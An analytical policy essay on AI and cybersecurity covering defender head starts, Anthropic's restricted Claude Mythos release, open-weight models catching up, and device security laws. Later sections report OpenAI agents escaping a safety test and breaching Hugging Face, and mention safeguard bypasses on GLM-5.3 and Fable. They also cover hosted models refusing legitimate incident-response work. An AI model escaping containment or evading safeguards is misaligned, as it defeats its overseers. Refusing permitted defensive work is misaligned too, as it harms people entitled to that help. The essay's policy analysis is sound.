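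In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argues that the balance exists between particular attackers and defenders, not across cyberspace as a whole. Chinese spies trying to enter an American government network face different costs from a criminal gang trying to enter a hospital, so AI could make the first attack harder and the second easier.

A technology can also favour attackers without causing more attacks. Halstead and Righetti define the balance between attack and defence as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to have a given chance of success. Suppose AI raises this ratio for a few leading states that don't want to release a worm, and also helps defenders fix vulnerabilities that more reckless groups might have used. The risk of a worm could then fall even though attacking had become relatively cheaper for those states.

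For worms, Halstead and Righetti list seven factors:

| Factor | Who gains from AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Unclear | Both sides can use it |
| Overlap between the two sides' discoveries | Unclear | Automation may increase it, but different models and prompts may reduce it |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can attack sooner |
| Writing patches | Defenders | They can release fixes sooner |
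| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to three months | AI does little to speed it up |
| Repairing software before release | Defenders, later on | Tested software gradually replaces old software |
| Warning shots | Defenders, later on | Major attacks lead people to improve security |

They forecast higher risk for the first two weeks to three months after a capable model's release, mainly because patches are installed slowly. They find the longer-term risk unclear. It depends on how many vulnerabilities AI keeps finding in released software, how much new software people write, and how much of it vendors repair before release. The table rests partly on their judgement, and its factors do not carry equal weight. For instance, warning shots help defenders only after an attack has done serious damage.

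### What a head start is worth

The formula for open vulnerabilities also shows what defenders gain by getting powerful AI before attackers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing tools find 10% of a program's vulnerabilities and a new model finds 90%.

| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find and fix | Open to attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new model | 10% | 10% | 9 |
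| Attackers have it first | 90% | 10% | 81 |
| Defenders have it first | 10% | 90% | 1 |
| Attackers catch up after defenders have finished | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| Attackers catch up when defenders have fixed one in seven of their discoveries | 90% | 13% | 78 |

If both sides received the model on the same day, attackers could begin exploiting the flaws they found while defenders were still writing and installing patches. The program would be nearly as exposed as if attackers had received the model first. A successful head start lets defenders install the patches before attackers get the model. But defenders who find almost every flaw and fix few of them gain almost nothing, which is important in the real case below.

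### The survey on release policies

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to compare three ways of releasing a model that would let a quarter of individual professional hackers develop elite exploits.

| Policy | What the public gets | What vetted defenders get |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights, with no safeguards | The same |
| Safeguarded release | Access through the developer's servers to a model that refuses hacking requests | The same |
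| Head start | Safeguarded access for four months, then the weights | Unrestricted access from the start |

The vetted defenders were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of professional bug hunters. Each wave of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents. With open release, the median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median forecaster put it at 15%. Each figure was at least three times the same group's estimate without the advance in AI.

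The median respondent in each group thought that either alternative would reduce this risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. The result compares each policy only with releasing an unrestricted model to everyone, so it is weak evidence that either would be enough.

Respondents thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Skilled attackers might get around the safeguards, or steal the weights, remove the refusals and sell exploits as a service. A developer monitoring use of its model would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate researchers. Those who doubted that a four-month head start was enough pointed out that defenders have a lot of software to check and would find it hard to decide what to fix first. Others worried that attackers could keep using the released model for years.

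When answering about safeguarded release, respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best of August 2024. Much stronger open-weight models now exist, so the answers probably overstate what one company can achieve by adding safeguards to its own model.

### Four months compared with the time repairs take

A vulnerability has to go through several stages before a head start protects anyone from it. If most machines are to have the patch by the time attackers get the model, the latest day on which defenders can find the vulnerability is

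*last useful day = length of head start − days to fix − days to install*

A four-month head start gives defenders about 120 days. In Anthropic's programme, fixing a severe vulnerability took two weeks on average. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it takes another two weeks to three months for 90% of users to install a fix. If that is right, defenders would have to find a vulnerability in the first 92 days for 90% of users to be protected before the head start ended, or in the first 16 days if installation took the full three months.

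These figures leave out the time needed to check that a report is correct and pass it to the right people. Even so, four months could be enough for a large company that already updates its users automatically, though it is much too short for organisations that take months to install patches.

A four-month head start is also shorter than the six to twelve months that new software takes to begin replacing old. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year. A vendor could use the head start to fix vulnerabilities in its next version, but most customers would still be running the old one when attackers got the model. Those customers would benefit from the head start only through the patches they install.

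### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

The closest thing to a real test began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to give the industry time to prepare.

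The partners found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities in the first month or so. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them severe. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those the model had rated severe. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and severe.

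Fixing the vulnerabilities was much slower than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 severe vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75, or about one in seven. Many reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic expected more patches soon. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public records for 2 November, which listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. About 4,900 reports were waiting with maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). At 15 fixes every eight weeks, clearing those reports would take about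 50 years.

More vulnerabilities have been fixed than the records show, because the records miss some fixes and do not appear to cover the partners' own software. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number that Anthropic had marked as fixed. Still, the gap between discovery and repair is so large that missing records probably do not explain all of it.

Part of the problem is checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and built a tool that lets maintainers scan their own projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, looked into 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Six were real but minor, and nine still needed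 a decision.

Companies that repair their own code do not have to persuade a volunteer to read a report, and they moved faster even with a weaker model. Customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The comparison is rough, since many of those vulnerabilities may have been minor, but it suggests that after a certain point defenders gain more from extra people to review and write fixes than from a stronger model.

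VulnCheck doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic implied, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. That is some evidence against the most alarming claims. But the number could also be low because defenders reached these vulnerabilities first, so it does not establish whether the restriction was unnecessary or successful.

One encouraging sign in the records is that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck treats this as a failure, arguing that when Anthropic leaves a vulnerability waiting, other people find and fix it. If so, independent searches often find the same vulnerabilities, which defence dominance requires. However, some duplicates may be the model reporting the same flaw twice.

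### How soon other models caught up

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of electricity, water and health care. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The first open-weight one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, arrived sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that it can also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

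CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. The first partners therefore had at most 163 days before anyone could download a model with similar abilities, about six weeks more than in the survey. The organisations that joined in June had at most 107 days. If a fix takes two weeks to write and three months to install, the first group could patch in time only the flaws it found in its first 59 days, and the second group only those it found in its first three. Most of the electricity, water and health-care providers were in the second group, and they are among the organisations that find it hardest to patch quickly.

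Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If GLM-5.3 came out in September, that would place it slightly behind Mythos Preview. But attackers do not need the best model. The agents that broke into 395 organisations through PaperCut at the end of August ran on a cheap open-weight model.

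A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in October, including the ones in PHP that attackers tried to exploit before a fix existed. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when the risks began to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign of the system working. The timing fits both the idea that GLM-5.3 helped attackers and the simpler explanation that defenders with powerful models were finding and publishing more vulnerabilities.

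### How a head start can fail

An attacker might steal the model's weights, which the developer could not recall. In the survey, the developer's security was good enough to stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker, which is far below what a state can attempt. Attackers could also reach a restricted model through an organisation that has access to it, though the developer can close a stolen account. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in during the head start, the chance of at least one such breach would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200.

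This makes it hard to extend access to everyone who needs it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. With that many accounts, attackers would almost certainly gain access to some. In August, Anthropic began offering customers the results of scans by Mythos 5 without direct access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). This lowers the risk, although an attacker who has somebody else's code could still try to have it scanned.

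A government with its own AI developers might not need to steal a model. It could train a comparable one in secret and use it before any company announced one, so defenders would not know they were behind. Their work would still have some value, because a state loses an exploit whenever a vendor independently finds and patches the same vulnerability. The US National Security Agency kept the exploit behind WannaCry for at least five years, and Microsoft might have patched the vulnerability much earlier if it had searched more thoroughly.

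Even a lasting lead may not protect defenders if a capability strongly favours attack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that if one model designs a toxin, a somewhat better model may be unable to find a cure. It adds that a lead can disappear as performance in a field approaches a ceiling, and the outcome then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Defenders have better prospects with software vulnerabilities, because a developer who finds one can usually remove it.

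Some defenders cannot use what they receive. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the best specialists. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about such organisations, which adopt new defences more slowly than attackers adopt AI. A hospital that received a list of 500 vulnerabilities might have nobody to read it, and could not rewrite its vendors' software anyway. It would gain more if the vendors got the model and sent out tested updates, though it would still have to install them and deal with its own reused passwords and unsafe settings.

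AI might eventually let networks find and patch their own vulnerabilities without waiting for vendors. Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier describe this idea in their Schneier on Security essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They call it speculation and ask who would be liable if a home-made patch broke something. For a hospital, that risk could be serious enough to rule the idea out.

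### Why a head start is also a restriction

A defender head start is a temporary ban on giving a model to everyone else. Hardening that depends on one therefore depends on a small amount of prohibition. Its length is

*head start = date attackers get a comparable model − date defenders get theirs*

Anthropic could choose only the second date. It restricted Mythos voluntarily, and Z.ai was free to publish GLM-5.3 at any time. A company that restricts its model on its own can't extend defenders' head start past the point when its least careful competitor catches up.

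A temporary restriction is nevertheless easier to justify than a permanent one because, even if it fails, defenders keep everything they fixed before it failed, which a failed ban doesn't offer. This helps only if they use the time well, and Anthropic's open-source programme had trouble doing so.

Restricting access to a model can also hinder defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that openness suits software better than military secrets, since software flaws are hard to hide and outsiders help to repair them. By this reasoning, keeping a model from most defenders could leave vulnerabilities open that they would have fixed. This harm is smaller if the few organisations with access write widely used software. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could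 affect more than 100 million people, so a patch from just one of them could protect many people.

Developers can give defenders access while still testing a model, which lengthens the defenders' head start without delaying anyone else's release. At the slower pace of installation, thirty extra days would have extended the June group's useful period from three days to 33. Paying people to check reports and write fixes would also help. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, defenders will have a similar period with each new generation, but they will also have to deal with any flaws left unfixed from the previous one.

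## Laws that require stronger security, and bans that get in its way

A head start gives vendors time to write patches, but it doesn't ensure that they write them or that anyone installs them. Governments can require both. Prohibition and hardening therefore overlap, because some hardening happens only if a law forbids the sale of insecure products. The two strategies can also conflict, since some restrictions on hacking tools and powerful AI hinder the people who defend networks.

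### Why people spend too little on security

The owner of an infected machine bears only part of the harm the infection causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a television box has a 10% chance of infection each year and that each infection costs the owner $10. If the reproduction number is 0.9, each infection eventually leads to about nine others. Securing the box then saves its owner $1 a year on average and saves other people $9. If securing it takes $5 worth of money and effort, the owner has no financial reason to do it, although it would save people $10 in total.

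Economists call the harm to others an externality. It persists even as security improves, because an owner whose neighbours have all patched is less likely to catch a worm and has less reason to pay for protection. Voluntary patching may therefore stop short of the containment threshold.

Device makers also have weak incentives to secure their products. A buyer can compare the price and picture quality of two TV boxes but not how well each resists attack, and a maker that pays for years of updates has to charge more than one that doesn't. The preamble to the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives both problems as reasons for the law: products have many vulnerabilities and receive inconsistent updates, and users lack the information to choose more secure ones.

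### Making somebody pay for the harm

One remedy is liability, which makes the maker of an insecure product pay for the damage. The maker can then choose the cheapest way to prevent it, and regulators do not have to foresee every flaw. But worms make it hard to prove who caused a loss. If a worm passed through thousands of devices from dozens of makers before it reached a hospital, the hospital would struggle to show whose flaw was to blame. The makers of the cheapest devices may also be abroad or unable to pay.

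The EU's revised product liability directive is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply security updates. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it would not help the hospital.

Liability can also discourage fast patching. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* describes liability as "largely undefined" when an AI system installs a faulty patch and disables medical devices. A company might one day face a negligence claim for not using AI to find its vulnerabilities, or for letting AI repair them without enough supervision. Until courts or legislators settle this, cautious organisations have a reason to keep automatic repair off. Legislators could help by protecting organisations from liability if they follow a recognised procedure for testing and reversing updates.

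### Minimum standards for devices

Minimum standards apply before a product goes on sale, so enforcing them doesn't require tracing an infection to its source. Britain's standards started with passwords. In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying a short list of factory-set user names and passwords. A device with its own random password would have resisted that attack, and should resist an AI worm that tries the same thing.

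Since 29 April 2024, makers of smart devices sold in Britain have had to meet basic security requirements, according to *Smart devices*, written by Carla V for the National Cyber Security Centre. *Regulations*, the government's guidance, lists three requirements. Makers must not use universal or easily guessable default passwords, and they must publish a way to report security problems and a minimum period for updates. Buyers can use the update period to compare products, but the rules do not require it to be any particular length.

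The EU law goes much further:

| | British rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Consumer devices that connect to a network | Most connectable hardware and software sold in the EU |
| Start date | 29 April 2024 | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| Default settings | No shared or easily guessable passwords | Secure by default, with few openings for attack |
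| Known vulnerabilities | A published way to report them | None that attackers could exploit at the time of sale, and repair "without delay" afterwards |
| Updates | A published minimum period | Normally free and, where applicable, automatic unless the user opts out |
| Length of support | The maker chooses | At least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less |

The EU rules also address the slow spread of fixes from one program to another. A maker that finds a vulnerability in a component it uses, including a free one, must tell the component's maintainers, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written. This could relieve some of the volunteers who cannot keep up with AI-generated reports, since companies that profit from the volunteers' software would have to do some of the repairs.

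### How much the new laws can achieve

There is still little evidence that these laws reduce infections. Before Britain's law existed, an impact assessment by the government department DCMS (2021) forecast that it would bring society a net benefit of about £6.8 billion, at a net cost to business of about £24 million a year. The EU's main requirements do not yet apply, and its first full review is due by December 2030. The best evidence for automatic updates by default is still Microsoft's experience with Windows XP, but Microsoft made that change without a law and is far more capable than the makers of cheap television boxes.

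Only the EU law's reporting duties apply so far. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that they began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are using a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72, and inform affected users. A warning within 24 hours is useful against a worm that doubles every 38 hours, which would grow by only about half in that time, but a worm that doubled every 1.2 hours would grow about a million-fold.

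The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that makers have to keep reporting security problems after support for a product ends, but no longer have to fix them. A company might therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are breaking into an old router, without having to fix the router.

Old devices will limit the law's effect for years. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them. If people keep television boxes for seven years and replace a seventh of them each year, 43% of the boxes in use at the end of 2030 will meet the new standards.

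Even after every old box has gone, some of the newer ones will have lost support. If makers offered only the minimum five years of support, about 71% of boxes would be receiving updates at any time. Stopping the worm in the earlier example, where home devices stay infected for six months, would require 98% to be immune. The law requires support to reflect how long people are likely to use a product, so a strict regulator could insist on seven years. Importers must also sell only products that comply, so authorities can pursue them when the maker is overseas. But a customer who buys a box directly from a foreign website may bypass the importer.

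### The Hugging Face investigation

Security rules can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events which passwords and keys the agents had touched, and which of their actions were decoys.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the log to leading AI models that run on their developers' servers. The analysis involved real attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and reports Hugging Face's statement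 that they refused much of the work.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally expect to take days, and the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left its systems. The company advised other organisations to have a suitable model tested and ready before an attack.

The case shows that safeguards can block legitimate emergency work, but it is weaker evidence that they do great damage, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and had the staff and hardware to run another model. A school or small hospital might have had no alternative. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, which its business is built around, though it wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

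David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). However, the attackers in this case were American models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for a test, so the incident also illustrates what such models can do with fewer safeguards.

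Whether a model should refuse a kind of request depends on who sends it and what they could do with the answer. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

*share of attackers × harm from helping one > share of defenders × benefit from helping one*

If one request in 100 comes from an attacker, refusal is justified only if helping that attacker would do more than 99 times as much harm as helping one defender does good. That could be true of a request to write a powerful new exploit. It is much less likely to be true of a request to explain an attack that has already happened, because the explanation teaches an attacker little. Developers could help defenders by treating these two kinds of request differently, although an attacker might disguise a request for an exploit as a request for an explanation.

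Refusals prevent little once attackers can download a model that is just as good, but governments may still push developers to refuse more. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that somebody had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. Developers will tend to refuse too often if they can lose a product over one such failure but lose much less by turning away a defender.

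### Open-weight models as a defence

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on the AI worm with Guan and colleagues, accepts that attackers can build replicating AI around open-weight models, but he thinks restricting the models is the wrong response. He believes that researchers need wide access to advanced AI to understand such threats, and that open-weight models are essential for building defences.

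His own research supports both sides of the dispute. The worm ran on a downloaded model, so no company could have stopped it by refusing requests or closing an account. But the team also needed a model it could run inside an isolated network and direct to attack machines, which a commercial service might not have allowed. The experiment gave defenders specific signs to look for, such as connections on unusual ports and the same password tried on one machine after another.

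Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that regulation would have to be global to be effective, which seems unachievable, so defenders need the best AI available. It urges the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced hacking abilities, since a ban could lead American defenders to use Chinese models instead. This argument against banning capable models does not by itself show that their weights should be public.

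Opponents of open release point out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released, or stop people from removing the safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. He expects them to be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face soon. He still opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, because they are cheap, private and useful for security work.

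It is hard to separate a model's defensive uses from its use in replication. GLM-5.2, for example, helped Hugging Face investigate an attack, and it was also the only open-weight model that completed the whole replication process in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

Attackers can keep using a released model forever, but as defenders fix the vulnerabilities it can find, it becomes less dangerous to machines that receive updates. It remains dangerous to machines that don't, including many home devices and industrial controllers. A law that gets most machines patched quickly therefore reduces the risk of open release and strengthens the case for it.

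Defenders might get most of the benefits of open-weight models without public release. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would run on its own hardware and not refuse. A developer could license such a model to selected organisations, though each copy would be another chance to steal the weights. Using freely available models has risks too. Educated Guesswork (2026) warns that a local model from an untrusted developer may behave maliciously, and recommends that trusted developers provide both hosted and open-weight models.

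Another option is to decide on releases case by case. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes assessing, at each level of capability, the risks of release and what additional protection is needed beforehand. For replicating AI, the assessment would have to cover both what the model could do and how many machines were still vulnerable.

### Exemptions for research and vetted access

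Laws against hacking tools face the same difficulty as safeguards on models. In Britain it is a crime to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it for a computer offence. A tool that searches a network for reused passwords could help an administrator or a thief, so its author may hesitate to share it. The proposed American ban on possessing AI that can hack could have made the Toronto experiment illegal.

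A common remedy is an exemption for good-faith research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy reassures researchers, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing them.

Good faith is also hard to define for self-copying software. Morris released his worm to demonstrate weak security, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a lawful safety test. An exemption that depended only on a researcher's purpose might have covered both. For replicating AI, an exemption would be safer if it also required an isolated network, outside monitoring and a promise to report any escape.

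Researchers can also limit what they publish. Guan and colleagues withheld their code, the name of the model and some details of the method, and consulted Canadian authorities before releasing the paper. They are working with their university on a way to vet researchers who want the code for defensive work. Withholding this material hinders criminals who want to copy the worm, but also scientists who want to check the results or test a defence against it.

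AI companies also vet users. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders greater use of its models. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* criticises such schemes because only a few hundred organisations have access to the most capable American models, and nobody can know in advance who will need it. Among the 395 organisations that attackers entered through PaperCut, there was no obvious group for a developer to approve first.

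An emergency route could help by letting a national response team confirm that an organisation was under attack and ask a developer to lift some restrictions for a few days. But attackers might pose as victims, and a real victim might have trouble proving its identity if the attackers controlled its email. Organisations could avoid much of this difficulty by registering in advance, which takes little effort but requires them to think about an attack before it happens.

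### Using the time that a restriction buys

Restrictions on AI can give these laws time to work. As with giving defenders a head start, any lasting benefit comes from what people secure before the restrictions fail.

How much defenders can secure during a delay depends greatly on how quickly people patch or replace their devices. Suppose that a restriction delays attackers by seven months, the upper end of the British estimate of how far open-weight models are behind, and that patches are ready on the first day. If administrators patched servers as quickly as they patched Exchange servers in 2021, nearly all the servers would be safe from the patched vulnerabilities within about a month. If ordinary users patched as quickly as they did from 2008 to 2014, about 77% would have the patches by the end of the seven months. If television boxes last seven years and become safer only when people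 replace them, the delay would protect about 8% of them.

Governments could make better use of the time gained by restricting a model by giving vendors access to it on condition that they fix the security flaws they find by a set date. A delay of a few months achieves little for devices that cannot receive updates unless owners replace them early or internet providers isolate them.
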